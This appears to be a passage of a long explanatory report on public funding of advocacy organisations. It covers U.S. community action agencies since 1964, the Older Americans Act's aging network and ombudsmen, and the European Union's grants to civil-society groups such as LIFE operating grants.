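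The grant formally went to a small Black college because the act exempted grants to colleges from the governor's veto, so the group's opponents had to stop the money in Washington. Senator John Stennis of Mississippi, who sat on the committee that controlled OEO's budget, accused the group of mismanagement and of using federal money for civil rights protests. Auditors did find poor records and some improper spending. OEO still gave the group another $5.6 million in early 1966, but that autumn it refused to renew the grant. It turned to a new organization, Mississippi Action for Progress, led by white moderates and more established Black leaders. After churches, unions and civil rights groups protested, OEO resumed funding the original group on a smaller scale, but the new organization continued to operate in part of the state.

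In December 1968, a few weeks before Johnson left office, the Department of Labor also signed a contract worth about $434,000 with the National Welfare Rights Organization, a federation of local groups made up mainly of Black mothers on welfare. The organization was to explain the new Work Incentive Program, which Congress had created to move people from welfare into work or training, to recipients and monitor how local offices ran it. The organization had fought against the program's compulsory parts, so the department was paying a critic to monitor the program, as a legislature might if it wanted to hear complaints about its own agencies. The contract paid for national staff, and some allies feared that it would make the organization more cautious. The organization ran short of money in the 1970s and closed in 1975.

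In Syracuse and Mississippi, funding became insecure once the organizing threatened a politician with influence in Washington. A mayor could complain to OEO, but a senator on the right committee could cut its entire budget. The Mississippi group survived longer than the Syracuse project partly because it had powerful allies outside the state, and probably also because it taught thousands of children, whose parents would notice if the preschools closed.

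### The mayors and Congress respond

In June 1965 the U.S. Conference of Mayors considered a resolution accusing OEO of "fostering class struggle" between poor people and existing agencies. Mayors Sam Yorty of Los Angeles and John Shelley of San Francisco sponsored it. The conference never voted on the resolution and instead set up a committee to talk with Vice President Hubert Humphrey, whom Johnson had asked to settle disputes over the program. Humphrey promised the mayors an important role and said that most of the money would go through the cities' main agencies, but he insisted that the law required the poor to take part.

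The fight was worst in Los Angeles. OEO had given about $17 million directly to individual agencies there but was withholding $22 million from the citywide agency that Yorty favored, because minority groups and the poor had too little say in it. Six days of rioting in the Watts neighborhood that August left 34 people dead. Yorty claimed that OEO's "reckless effort to incite the poor" had helped cause the riot, and Shriver denied it. By August 23 an envoy from Washington had arranged a compromise, under which the city set up a new agency with the minority representation OEO wanted.

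The program also had critics inside the administration. In November 1965 *The New York Times* reported that the Budget Bureau wanted the poor to carry out programs and not to design them. (The official history misdates the article to 1966.) Shriver answered that OEO's policy had not changed. He rejected any fixed percentage of seats and said that 90 percent of the boards already had members from the areas they served, and that these members made up an average of 30 percent of those boards. If the remaining boards had none, the average for all boards was 27 percent.

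In 1966 Congress required that representatives of the poor make up at least a third of each board, although Shriver had resisted a fixed percentage. On Shriver's figures, this raised their average share by only about six percentage points. The more important change was that the poor had to choose these representatives themselves, so a mayor could no longer fill the seats with residents he trusted.

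By June 1966 the mayors had largely accepted the program. That month their conference asked the president and Congress to expand it through citywide agencies whose boards included both local government and the people affected. Mayor John Lindsay of New York told a Senate committee that the early disagreements had given way to clear support. The mayors had reason to be content, because in most large cities the money now went through an agency with city government representatives on its board.

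Many members of Congress were less satisfied. Representative Edith Green of Oregon, a Democrat, complained in 1967 that the agencies "now have no responsibility, we just give them the money". Her amendment gave state and local governments the right to become the community action agency themselves or to designate another organization, so a private group could no longer become one on its own. A board could have at most 51 members. A third had to be public officials, at least a third still had to represent the poor, and the rest came from other important groups in the community. On Philadelphia's 30-member board, the city's share would have gone from at most six seats to ten.

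John Brademas, a fellow Democrat, warned that the amendment would turn the program into a "patronage football". By July 1968, officials had moved to take over existing private agencies in fewer than 10 percent of cases. But local governments could influence an agency without replacing it, because a director who knew that the county could designate another agency the next year had a good reason not to organize a rent strike against the county.

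| Event | What it changed |
| --- | --- |
| Mayors' protest, 1965 | No law. Humphrey became the mayors' channel to OEO and promised them a role |
| Amendment on vetoes, 1965 | OEO's director could override a governor's veto of a community action project |
| Board rule, 1966 | Representatives chosen by the poor had to fill at least a third of the seats |
| Green Amendment, 1967 | State and local governments could take over or designate the agency, and public officials had to fill a third of the seats |

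Congress also limited the program through its budget, beginning in 1966 to reserve community action money for particular services. A local agency could spend unrestricted money on whatever it thought most useful, including organizers. For the 1966–67 fiscal year, Congress set aside $352 million for Head Start and left $323 million for communities to use as they wished. John Wofford, a former deputy director of the program, calculated that by July 1967 the unrestricted money was not enough even to renew all the existing projects. An agency's board could therefore have little to decide even if the agency followed every rule about participation.

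### How common the conflict was

By 1967 there were more than 1,000 community action agencies, and only a few were involved in the famous quarrels. To get a more typical picture, LaRochelle (2018), in *Reassessing the History of the Community Action Program, 1963–1967*, used archives to find out what the program's designers had intended and built a dataset of 98 agencies to see what happened in practice. He found that the designers had three models in mind, which he calls coordination, collaboration and mobilization, and that communities drew on all three. New Haven's corporation, which brought existing agencies together, is an early example of coordination, while the Syracuse trainees were engaged in mobilization.

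Most of the 98 agencies worked fairly harmoniously with local governments and welfare organizations. LaRochelle also concludes that the Green Amendment curtailed the program's experimental and participatory spirit. These findings are consistent if the amendment responded to conflicts at a minority of agencies but applied to all of them.

Harmony, though, could mean either that the poor and city hall agreed on what to do or that the poor had too little influence to cause conflict. The sample also covers less than a tenth of the agencies, and a count of agencies gives a small rural county the same weight as Los Angeles. Even if nine agencies in ten were peaceful, the rest could have accounted for a large part of the money and of the poor population.

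Internal reports on terminated programs, included in the Office of Economic Opportunity's history, support the view that open conflict was unusual. In Reno County, Kansas, the board had not met for six months, and the director and his assistant had resigned. Agencies in Montana and South Dakota could not find enough local interest to start a program. In East Boston, a community squabble had left the agency with four aides, who did not know what their jobs were. One of the few cases of real opposition was at King Ferry, New York, where farmers refused to let migrant workers attend programs whenever there were beans to pick. The farmers also blocked a plan to give the workers one good meal a day because they believed hungry people picked more.

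Few evaluations at the time tested whether organizing the poor changed anything. James Vanecko, a sociologist at the National Opinion Research Center in Chicago, came closest in *Community Mobilization and Institutional Change* (1969). He compared community action agencies in 50 cities and asked whether local institutions such as schools and welfare agencies had become more responsive to the poor. These institutions had changed more where the agency focused on organizing neighborhoods than where it focused on providing services.

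Vanecko's result favors the reformers, but it does not prove that the organizing caused the change. A city with a sympathetic mayor and open-minded school officials might both tolerate organizers and improve its schools. To separate the effect of organizing from the effect of a city's willingness to change, a researcher would need to compare equally willing cities that differed only in how much organizing took place.

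Other evidence from the period is weaker. In 1968, a national advisory council established by the act contacted nearly 2,600 governors, mayors, county officials and organizations and recommended more money for community action, but it mainly collected opinions. OEO claimed that youth programs had cut juvenile delinquency by 60 percent in one part of St. Louis, but it did not compare the area with a similar one that had no program. Its figure of about 85,000 poor people working as agency aides in fiscal year 1967 is easier to believe, since the agencies knew whom they paid. Employing that many was a considerable success by the standard of what Kravitz remembered the drafters intending.

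### Was it a misunderstanding or a strategy?

Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who had helped to plan the antipoverty bill as an assistant secretary of labor, thought the government had blundered. In *Maximum Feasible Misunderstanding* (1969), he argued that several incompatible ideas of community action had passed into law under one name. Many officials believed the participation clause would do little more than stop southern governments from excluding Black residents. Reformers then used it to organize the poor against local authorities, relying on a social theory that nobody had properly tested.

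The record of 1964 supports much of this. The drafters had not discussed control of the agencies, Congress had not asked what the clause meant, and Daley was sure the bill gave him powers it did not. Yarmolinsky later admitted that he and his colleagues had not foreseen how strongly poor people would react to the chance to affect their own lives.

But confusion among the drafters does not explain OEO's later behavior. Shriver's staff refused Tate's proposal in the agency's first month of operation and kept insisting on the participation of the poor through a year of complaints from mayors. They knew this caused conflict and thought participation was worth the conflict. Moynihan's account also makes the program look more turbulent than LaRochelle's data suggest it usually was.

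Richard Cloward, whose theory of delinquency had influenced the program, and Frances Fox Piven thought that what Moynihan considered a mistake was a political calculation. In *Regulating the Poor* (1971) they pointed out that millions of Black southerners had moved to northern cities, where they could vote and where the Democratic Party needed their support. White politicians ran those cities and gave them few jobs or services. The national party could not easily force its mayors to share, so the administration sent money directly to Black neighborhoods. Piven and Cloward argued that this money also absorbed protest by giving local leaders salaries, offices and programs to run.

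Piven and Cloward's theory explains why a Democratic administration would bypass Democratic mayors, which is otherwise puzzling. It also fits the concern for minority seats in Los Angeles and Philadelphia. It explains the program's geography less well. OEO funded agencies in rural Kansas, Idaho and Montana, where there were few Black votes to win, and Head Start sent recruiters to the poorest counties in the country. Perhaps the administration spread the money widely to get votes in Congress, but that is a different strategy from the one Piven and Cloward described.

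The drafters recalled talking about jobs, services and the failures of welfare agencies, which also gives the theory little support. Politicians do not always announce their electoral motives, and Johnson's advisers could have approved the plan for reasons the drafters did not share. Still, an administration deliberately building a rival to the mayors would probably not have sent Humphrey to reassure them as soon as they objected. There is better evidence that the program turned out to have electoral uses than that officials designed it around them.

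The claim that the program absorbed protest, a form of co-optation, is about effects, so it doesn't depend on what anyone intended. The official agency in Syracuse took back the money for organizing, and in Mississippi OEO moved part of its support to a more moderate group. Both events show federal officials trying to contain protest after paying for it, sometimes generously. Vanecko's finding also counts against a simple version of the argument, since agencies that organized neighborhoods seem to have got more out of local institutions.

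Later historians have paid less attention to Washington and more to the people who ran the local programs. The essays in *The War on Poverty: A New Grassroots History* (2011), which Annelise Orleck and Lisa Gayle Hazirjian edited, describe poor people, many of them Black women, who used federal grants to build clinics, preschools and political organizations. In *A Chance for Change* (2016), Crystal Sanders tells the story of the Mississippi preschools from the point of view of the women who worked in them. In this account, community action mainly produced a generation of local leaders who had learned to run meetings, manage budgets and bargain with officials.

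In 1966, David Grossman, a former official of the program, thought that Black residents interpreted the participation clause in light of the civil rights movement and its ideas of participatory democracy. The Civil Rights Act gave minorities legal rights, and the antipoverty money helped poor people use them. The political scientist Peter Eisinger later surveyed Black elected officials and found that a substantial minority had experience in community action.

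It is harder to know how many of them would have entered politics without the program. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 opened southern elections to Black candidates at about the same time, and community action agencies tended to recruit people who were already active. The program's contribution was probably largest in places like rural Mississippi, where white employers and officials controlled most other paid positions open to Black residents. In cities with established Black churches, unions and newspapers, potential leaders had more alternatives.

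Moynihan is therefore most convincing about how the clause became law, while the historians better explain how some communities used it. Those communities' gains are compatible with the peaceful majority LaRochelle describes, because a woman could learn to run an organization without picketing city hall.

### What is left of community action

Community action agencies still exist, but their federal money now comes through the states, which the 1964 act had largely bypassed. According to the Office of Community Services' *History and Structure of CSBG*, Congress merged the Community Action Program and several other sources of money into the Community Services Block Grant in 1981. A block grant gives the states a sum for a broad purpose and lets them administer it. The states have limited discretion over this grant, because the law requires them to pass at least 90 percent of the money to eligible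 local bodies, most of which are community action agencies.

The three-part board also survives. On the board of a private agency, elected officials or their representatives hold a third of the seats, and democratically chosen representatives of low-income residents hold at least a third. The other members come from groups such as business, labor, religious bodies and education. But current law forbids agencies to use the grant for voter registration or for driving people to the polls, so a project like the one in Syracuse would now break the conditions of its grant if it registered voters.

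The grant is small by the standards of the 1960s. The *Community Services Block Grant FY 2026 Spend Plan* allots $762.8 million of the roughly $775 million total to states, territories and tribes. The $323 million that Congress left unrestricted in 1966–67 would be worth roughly $3 billion today, about four times the 2026 total.

The Community Services Block Grant also has a weak legal basis. Congress last renewed the program in 1998, and its funding authorization ran out in fiscal year 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Community Services Block Grants (CSBG)*. Congress has kept the agencies open by continuing to provide money each year, but their supporters have to win that funding again in every budget.

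The White House's *Budget of the U.S. Government for Fiscal Year 2027*, published in April 2026, proposes to abolish the grant "for the sixth time". It calls the program a "duplicative slush fund for woke Community Action Agencies" and cites government audits that found the program could not show whether it reduces the causes of poverty. That criticism is serious, and supporters could have made it themselves at any time since the 1960s, because the early evaluations measured so little. The budget's examples of waste are less persuasive: diversity focus groups in California, clean energy in Wisconsin housing, and picture books in Head Start centers, although Head Start has its own, much larger budget. None of them involves organizing poor people to pressure officials, which is what alarmed the mayors in 1965.

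The agencies have their own lobby in Washington, the National Community Action Foundation. The administration proposed ending the grant in its 2026 budget. In the foundation's *Responding to the Administration's FY2026 Budget Request* (2025), its head, David Bradley, said the news was "blindsiding" governments and organizations that had never expected such a popular program to become a target, though by the White House's count presidents had already made the same proposal four times. Bradley was right about the program's support in Congress, which rejected the proposal and funded the grant for 2026.

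Funding for 2027 was still in dispute that November. Johnson (2026) reported in *Appropriations Chair Collins Releases FY27 HUD Spending Bill Ahead of Thanksgiving Recess* that Congress had until December 11 to extend temporary funding for federal programs or face a government shutdown.

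## The Older Americans Act and the aging network

President Johnson signed the Older Americans Act in July 1965, less than a year after the Economic Opportunity Act. Both laws funded local agencies that served a group of people and spoke for them. But the Older Americans Act sends money through state governments, which community action had largely bypassed, and makes advocacy a legal duty of the agencies it funds.

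These agencies, the federal and state offices above them, and the service providers below them make up the "aging network". They mostly deliver meals, drive people to the doctor and send helpers to people's homes. *What to Know About the Older Americans Act* (2025), a brief from the health-policy research organization KFF, cites a federal estimate that about one older American in six uses these services.

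### How the money reaches an area agency

The 1965 act created the Administration on Aging inside the federal health department and let it make grants to the states. Congress added the local level in 1973, when it told states to divide their territory into planning areas and choose one "area agency on aging" to plan and coordinate services in each. The 1973 amendments also authorized grants for senior centers and gave a permanent legal basis to a program of part-time jobs for poor older workers, which had begun as a War on Poverty experiment.

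The Administration on Aging now pays 56 state and territorial agencies, which pay more than 600 area agencies. The area agencies provide services themselves or hire local providers, of which KFF counts nearly 30,000. Conover and Moore, of the National Association of Counties, put the number of area agencies at 614. County governments house 31 percent of them and regional councils another 23 percent. Most of the others are private nonprofits.

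The federal rules in eCFR's *Grants to State and Community Programs on Aging* (2024) require a state to offer the role of area agency on aging first to a local government whose boundaries roughly match the planning area. This gives county officials a right to the kind of control that mayors had to win back from community action agencies.

The federal government distributes most of the money by formula. Each state's share depends on how many Americans aged 60 or over live there, and the state then uses its own formula to divide the money among its planning areas. The state needs an approved plan, but area agencies do not submit federal grant applications for this money, so a federal official cannot reject one because of what an agency says.

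A large state that receives $40 million under Title III, the main part of the Act, may keep 5 percent, or $2 million, to administer the program. (A small state may keep $750,000 even if that is more than 5 percent.) The area agencies may spend up to a tenth of the remaining $38 million on administration. That leaves at least $34.2 million for meals, transport, caregiver support and other services, including some of the work of developing them. The state and its localities must also contribute. Federal money may cover at most 85 percent of the cost of meals, so $1 million worth of meals requires $150,000 from other sources, at least $50,000 of it from the state.

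### A legal duty to advocate

The Act requires the Assistant Secretary for Aging, who heads the Administration on Aging, to be an "effective and visible advocate" for older people within the federal government. The rules in eCFR require the state agency to be "the effective and visible advocate for older adults within the State". eCFR's *Mission of the area agency* requires an area agency to be "the lead on all aging issues on behalf of all older individuals" in its area and lists advocacy first among its functions. An older version of the rules, which PocketLaw reproduces, called the area agency a "public advocate" for better services.

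An agency can use the administrative share of its grant to pay for the advocacy it has a duty to do, because the rules define administration to include whatever fulfills the agency's mission.

As advocates, state agencies must review the budgets, laws, regulations, hearings and tax levies that affect older people, at every level of government, and recommend changes. They must also train organizations that represent older people and comment on other bodies' applications for public money. The earlier rules gave area agencies similar duties and required them to ask the public what older people needed and represent older people's interests to officials.

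These duties do not override a ban on lobbying with federal funds, under the rules for both state agencies (eCFR) and area agencies (CustomsMobile). Under the area agency rules, they also do not override the separate limits on private nonprofits. The law that funds the health department each year has long barred grant recipients from using the money to influence pending legislation or regulation, or to promote a tax increase. Normal dealings between the executive and legislative branches are exempt, which gives an area agency inside a county government more freedom than a private one.

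Suppose a county is about to vote on a property tax to pay for home-delivered meals. The area agency can spend federal money on counting the people on its waiting list and publishing an analysis of what the tax would do for them, but it must use other money to print leaflets asking for a yes vote. It has an interest in the result, since Conover and Moore report that 55 percent of area agencies rely on local government for additional programs. Its legal duty to comment on the levy and its wish for a larger budget would both lead it to speak up, so an outsider cannot easily tell which one motivated it.

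The duty to advocate is harder to carry out against one's own superiors. A state agency belongs to the governor's administration, so its director can argue for older people in private but can rarely campaign against the governor's budget. In this respect the agency is more like the consumer advocates some states employ in utility cases than like an independent group. Private area agencies have more freedom, although the state designates them and passes on their money. To remove an area agency, a state must give it notice and a chance for a hearing, and the agency can appeal to a federal board. Advocacy alone would be a weak ground for removal because it is part of the agency's mission.

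### An advocate inside the state government

The Act's strongest provisions for advocacy cover residents of nursing homes and assisted living facilities, many of whom are too ill or too afraid of the staff to complain. Every state must have a long-term care ombudsman, who investigates residents' complaints and represents their interests to the facility and to government. In 2024, paid and volunteer ombudsmen made nearly 380,000 visits to more than 50,000 facilities and investigated over 205,000 complaints, according to KFF.

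The ombudsman program resembles the "fire alarm" oversight that McCubbins and Schwartz described, except that ombudsmen have to go around asking residents whether they have problems. Erick Montealegre, a former ombudsman in Florida, told senators that many residents had no idea what an ombudsman was until he explained (Senate Special Committee on Aging, *Renewing Our Commitment*, 2026). He described the job as more about cooperation than compliance, and said that most of the problems he dealt with had persisted because managers did not know about them.

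Other problems are the state's own fault. States license and inspect nursing homes, and their Medicaid programs pay for most of the residents. An ombudsman who says that inspectors overlooked neglect, or that the state pays too little for adequate staffing, is criticizing the state government. Yet many ombudsmen work for that government, often in its agency on aging. The state may instead contract with an outside organization, and area agencies run some local programs. Duana Patton, who heads an area agency in Ohio, told the same hearing that her agency runs one.

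Federal rules are meant to protect the ombudsman from the employer. The ombudsman controls the program's files, and neither the ombudsman nor a deputy may normally reveal who complained. The state must spend a minimum amount on the program each year. It does not have to match the federal money, so a legislature cannot block the grant by refusing to contribute. A state with its own ombudsman law must still meet its federal obligations. Related rules require the ombudsman to comment on laws and policies that affect residents, and exempt the office from state lobbying bans that would conflict with the Act.

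An ombudsman who annoys the governor can still lose the job. Brian Lee, Florida's ombudsman, left in February 2011, shortly after asking nursing homes to disclose who owned them. He said Governor Rick Scott's administration had forced him out. Scott, who now chairs the Senate Aging Committee, has since led the effort to renew the Act.

### The jobs program and the national groups

The 1973 jobs program, now called the Senior Community Service Employment Program, sent more federal money to national lobbies than any other part of the Act. It pays low-income people aged 55 or over to work part-time for public agencies and charities. The Department of Labor finances it but has always relied on national organizations to run much of it. In 2005 Congress provided about $439 million for about 100,000 workers, and 13 of the 69 grantees were national organizations, according to GAO's *Senior Community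 Service Employment Program*.

The National Council of Senior Citizens was the most controversial recipient. In *National Council of Senior Citizens Feeds Mostly at Public Trough*, a Heritage Foundation paper, Moffit, Wittmann and Griffin (1995) took their figures from the council's 1993 tax filing, which reported that $72.9 million of its $76.0 million total came from government, the 96 percent that other critics cite. According to the paper, about $61 million came from the jobs program over roughly a year, and another $10 million came from a similar program that placed older workers at the Environmental Protection Agency.

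Most of this money may have gone to the workers. Current law requires grantees of the jobs program to spend at least 75 percent of the money on participants' wages and benefits. If the council had spent that share of both grants on them, they would have received about $53 million. Government would still have supplied about 87 percent of the remaining $23 million or so.

The council could have financed a good deal of lobbying without federal money, because it had about $3 million from other sources. Its political action committee gave at least $85,000 to Democratic candidates in the 1994 elections and nothing to Republicans, and in 1995 the council campaigned against the Republicans' plans for Medicare. Moffit and colleagues had no evidence that it charged any of this to a grant, but they argued that the grants subsidized its advocacy anyway. That is plausible, because grant money for overhead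 frees private money for lobbying. Current law normally allows 13.5 percent of a jobs grant for administration, which on $61 million would be about $8.2 million, more than twice the council's private income.

Labor unions and Democratic politicians helped found the council in 1961 to campaign for Medicare, years before the jobs program began. The program's grants made the council much larger, but its political work could continue without them. When the council closed in 2001, the unions backed a successor, the Alliance for Retired Americans, while a separate nonprofit, Senior Service America, continued the jobs program.

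AARP, the largest organization of older Americans, shows how little a grant may matter to a group with other income. In the mid-1990s it received tens of millions of dollars a year in federal grants, much of it for the same jobs program. Dues, advertising and royalties on insurance sold to its members brought in far more. In 1995 Senator Alan Simpson of Wyoming held hearings on AARP and won a rule that bars tax-exempt organizations of AARP's class from receiving federal grants if they lobby. AARP has since run its jobs program through its charitable foundation.

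Small groups had fewer alternatives. NAPCA, which serves older Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders, was one of the 13 national grantees when it testified to the Senate in 2006. It supported renewing the Act and devoted its own comments to the program that funded it. The National Council on Aging (2025), another grantee, emailed supporters asking them to help get the program's money "flowing again" and protect it from cuts.

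The Capital Research Center, a conservative watchdog, concedes that groups are allowed to lobby for programs they depend on and should be expected to, but it doubts that paying these groups is an effective way to help older workers. This objection is better than the charge of illegal subsidy because evidence about the workers' later jobs and earnings could settle it.

### White House conferences

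Officials also helped older people's groups form by inviting them to meetings. According to AllGov's *Administration for Community Living*, President Truman held the first National Conference on Aging in 1950, and the first White House Conference on Aging was in 1961. Later presidents held one about every ten years. The conferences gave organizers a date, a list of possible allies and an official audience, much as Charles Nagel's invitations had for business in 1912.

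The National Council of Senior Citizens formed in the year of the first White House conference, where Medicare was the main dispute. Before the 1971 conference, Black professionals who thought the planners were neglecting Black older people formed the National Caucus on the Black Aged. The caucus later became a national grantee of the jobs program. In 1980, a preparatory meeting on older women in Des Moines, Iowa, led directly to the founding of the Older Women's League.

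The 1971 conference also led to a larger budget for the Act. President Nixon, who was about to run for re-election, promised the delegates he would raise the Administration on Aging's funding almost fivefold, to $100 million. The amendments that created the area agencies followed less than two years later.

The conferences probably affected when groups formed more than whether they did. The founders of the Black caucus would have had their grievance without a conference, and unions backed the council. The conferences contributed nothing to AARP. Ethel Percy Andrus, a retired school principal, founded it in 1958, and its early growth depended on offering health insurance that older people could not easily buy elsewhere.

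### Who gains, and where the political strength comes from

The political scientist Robert Binstock argued in *Interest-Group Liberalism and the Politics of Aging* (1972) that the aging groups had used their access to officials to win modest programs that paid organizations to serve older people but did little to relieve severe poverty. In *The Aging Enterprise* (1979), the sociologist Carroll Estes similarly criticized the whole industry of agencies, professionals and businesses that made their living by serving older people. She argued that the Older Americans Act offered services to people who often needed income, and left local agencies to solve a national problem with very little money.

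She was right about the money. The Act received $2.37 billion in fiscal 2024, or about $29 for each of the 82.5 million Americans aged 60 or over. The case for replacing services with income is weaker. Dividing the whole sum among the poorest tenth of older Americans would have given each about $290 a year. The 1.3 million people who had meals delivered in 2023 got an average of 139 meals each, which would have cost more than $290 to buy and deliver.

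The services also reach poor people more than one would expect from Binstock's argument. KFF reports that 39 percent of the users of selected services live below the poverty level, roughly four times the rate among older people in general. This is a good result for a program that forbids agencies to turn anyone away for having too much income. Spending figures cannot fully rebut Estes's criticism, though, because the money spent on feeding older people also pays the providers. Her criticism applies more to nursing homes and other businesses that depend on Medicaid and Medicare than to a county meal program.

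While Binstock and Estes asked who got the money, Henry Pratt and Andrea Campbell asked why older people had political influence. In *The Gray Lobby* (1976), Pratt credited much of this influence to organizations. A mass movement for old-age pensions, led by the California doctor Francis Townsend, had flourished in the 1930s and then faded. The groups of the 1960s were more durable, partly because they had steadier funding from sources such as the unions behind the National Council of Senior Citizens and the insurance business behind AARP.

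In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), Campbell argued that an earlier program, Social Security, had turned older people into a strong constituency. It gave them income, free time in retirement, and a reason to watch what Congress did. It also gave parties and interest groups a reason to court them. As benefits grew, older people's political participation rose relative to younger people's. Poorer retirees, who rely most on the benefits, were especially active in defending them, although in most of American politics richer people are more active.

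The Older Americans Act can explain only a little of this strength. Older people's groups helped to win Medicare in 1965, and in 1972 Congress raised Social Security benefits by 20 percent and tied later increases to prices. Both happened before area agencies existed. Medicare, which became law in the same month as the Act and involved far more money, could also explain why about half of the groups for older people in Walker's survey were founded after 1965. Social Security now pays out about 600 times as much as the Act's programs receive.

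The Act's budget is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the network is powerful. According to KFF, it grew by 23 percent between 2014 and 2024, while the population aged 60 or over grew by 28 percent and prices rose by 33 percent. Funding per older person therefore fell by about 27 percent after inflation. Social Security benefits rose automatically with prices over the same period.

The Act matters more for people whom the big groups would overlook. Social Security does not provide an ombudsman for nursing home residents with dementia, and AARP's insurance business did not create a lobby for elderly immigrants. Locally, an area agency may be the only organization with paid staff whose job is to notice when a county budget cuts the bus route to the clinic.

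### Lobbying for its own renewal

The Act's authorization, which includes suggested spending levels, expired at the end of fiscal 2024. Congress has continued to fund the Act's programs, as it has the community action grant, whose authorization has also expired.

The Senate passed a renewal unanimously in December 2024, and congressional leaders added it to a large year-end spending bill, which then collapsed. USAging, the area agencies' national association, blames a quarrel among Republicans over the size of the package in its *Older Americans Act Reauthorization 2024-2025*. KFF attributes the collapse to pressure from Donald Trump, then president-elect, and Senator Angela Alsobrooks, a Maryland Democrat, blames a tweet by Elon Musk. None of these explanations concerns older people, so the network had probably done about as much as a lobby can.

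In 2025 the Trump administration withheld more than $1 billion that Congress had appropriated for the Act's programs, then released it. It also announced 10,000 layoffs across the health department and a plan to dissolve the Administration for Community Living (ACL), the parent body of the Administration on Aging, and move its work to a new agency for children, families and communities. KFF reported staff cuts in ACL's budget, policy and regional offices. ACL still exists, at least on paper, since Conover and Moore name it as the administrator in a brief that includes the 2026 budget.

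That autumn's government shutdown hurt local agencies more directly. KSMU's *Federal funding uncertainty puts Missouri senior services at risk as deadline approaches* (2026) describes an area agency in Jefferson City that kept all its services open but froze hiring and put more people on the waiting list for help with household chores. Others in Missouri cut services or sent staff home without pay. After a shutdown, money takes four to eight weeks to pass through the federal and state offices. This chain of offices protects an area agency from a hostile federal official, but it also delays the agency's payments.

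On the 36th day of the shutdown, Alsobrooks asked Patton, who was also president of USAging's board, what it meant for families when the federal agency lost staff and structure. Patton praised the Act's design and local agencies' ability to adapt, and did not criticize the cuts. She may have been cautious because her agency depended on the administration, or because she needed Republican votes for the renewal. USAging had been more outspoken in May, when it joined more than 50 national groups in calling on Congress to protect the Act, according to USAging's *Advocacy*.

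For fiscal 2026 the administration proposed level funding for most of the Act's services but wanted to cut an Alzheimer's program from $32 million to $17 million. It also proposed ending the jobs program, according to FinanceBuzz. Congress provided $2.372 billion for the Act, by Conover and Moore's count, almost the same amount as two years earlier and $392 million below the authorized level. The jobs program also continued, and the Department of Labor's *Program Year 2026 Planning Instructions and Allotments* still includes national grantees.

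Nearly every level of the network lobbied for these results. USAging gives its members talking points and templates for a letter to Congress and an alert to "activate your grassroots networks". The counties' association urges its members to ask for substantial increases. In May 2026, Meals on Wheels America (2026) brought 34 leaders of local meal providers to Washington to request $2.285 billion for nutrition alone, nearly as much as the whole Act receives. The group says federal money makes up at least half the budget at six in ten local providers.

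Private foundations also helped. Grantmakers In Aging's *Older Americans Act* describes how their campaign exceeded its $450,000 goal and claims that the campaign "helped secure the 2024 OAA reauthorization", although that bill never became law. Federal rules don't restrict the use of this money for the meetings and policy analysis behind a campaign.

The Senate again passed a renewal unanimously in July 2026, this time through fiscal 2030, according to the Senate HELP Committee's *Chairman Cassidy, Sanders Applaud Senate Advancement of Bipartisan Reauthorization*. The House still had to pass it. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York, a sponsor, acknowledged in BTPM's *Gillibrand lauds Senate for passing co-sponsored bill to renew key support* (2026) that the lapse had caused little disruption to services, which helps explain why a bill no senator opposed could wait so long. In October the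 National Council on Aging and Meals on Wheels America were still campaigning for it.

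## How the European Union funds civil-society organisations

The European Union funds civil-society organisations, its term for non-profit bodies, independent of government, that represent a group or a cause. The term includes trade unions, employers' associations and religious institutions, as well as non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that campaign on issues such as poverty, health or the environment. These groups speak for people in 27 countries that have no single common language or newspaper. The money usually comes from the European Commission, the EU's executive, which also drafts the laws the groups try to influence.

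### Why the Commission wanted Europe-wide groups

In the early 1970s, a Commission official drafting a law on drinking water could consult national ministries and farmers, who had a European federation, but consumers had at best national groups. The free-rider problem is worse at the European level because a national group that pays for an office in Brussels shares the benefits with groups in every other country.

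Environmental groups founded the European Environmental Bureau in 1974 with the Commission's encouragement. Commission money helped to start the European Women's Lobby and the European Anti-Poverty Network in 1990, and the main social networks formed a joint platform in 1995. Johansson and Kalm's *The Dual Role of European Union Civil Society Organizations* describes this as a common pattern, in which EU money and access to officials often led to the creation of the Brussels umbrella groups, and officials expected expertise and knowledge of local conditions in return.

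The Commission also wanted allies, and in the mid-1990s it paid for 86 projects against social exclusion even though national governments had failed to agree on a new European anti-poverty program. The United Kingdom sued, and in May 1998 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission could not fund significant projects without a specific law authorizing the spending. The Commission then froze many of its budget lines while it checked their legal basis, which delayed payments to NGOs that had nothing to do with the case. Because of the ruling, operating grants now depend on programs such as LIFE, which the European Parliament and the member states enact.

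A crisis of legitimacy gave the Commission another motive for funding these groups. All its members resigned in March 1999 after a report on mismanagement and favouritism, and three months later turnout in a European election fell below half for the first time. In a January 2000 discussion paper, the Commission estimated that it was already giving NGO projects over €1 billion a year, mostly for work outside the EU. It argued that European networks of NGOs could represent people with few other ways to be heard and help to form a European public opinion.

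The Commission's July 2001 White Paper on European governance made participation one of five principles of good governance, along with openness, accountability, effectiveness and coherence. The Commission promised minimum standards for consultation. It also offered closer partnerships to groups that could show they were open and representative, since a group that represented nobody could not make the Commission's decisions more legitimate.

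Article 11 of the Treaty on European Union put some of these ideas into law in December 2009. It requires the EU's institutions to give citizens and representative associations the chance to make their views known in all areas of EU action, and to maintain an "open, transparent and regular dialogue" with them. The Commission must also consult widely with the parties concerned, and a million citizens from enough member states can ask it to propose a law.

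Article 11 does not mention money. Parliament has asked for NGO funding since the 1990s, and began doing so more than a decade before the article took effect, although Civil Society Europe (2025), a network of civil-society organisations, cites the article as the reason for these requests. There is still a reasonable argument for funding based on Article 11, because the Commission can hardly hold a regular dialogue with patients or homeless people across Europe if they have no organisation that can afford to take part. But the Commission could meet that need in other ways, such as paying travel costs, so a group that loses its grant cannot easily claim that the treaty entitles it to one.

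### One LIFE operating grant, step by step

LIFE is the EU's program for the environment and climate. Most of its money goes to projects, but a small part pays the running costs of environmental groups. In May 2026, CINEA, a Commission agency, opened the competition for 2027. The rules are in two European Commission documents, *Framework Partnership Agreements for operating grants to support non-profit organisations* (2026) and *LIFE Specific Operating Grant Agreements* (2026).

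An applicant must be a private, non-profit body, independent of government, political parties and commercial interests, with a structure and activities in at least three participating countries. It submits two applications. The first, of up to 90 pages and due on September 8, 2026, is for a framework agreement covering the group's 2027 and 2028 financial years. The agreement sets out general objectives and outlines the work but provides no money. The second, of up to 45 pages and due two weeks later, is for a grant for 2027 alone. A group with a framework agreement must apply again for a 2028 grant, which the agreement does not guarantee.

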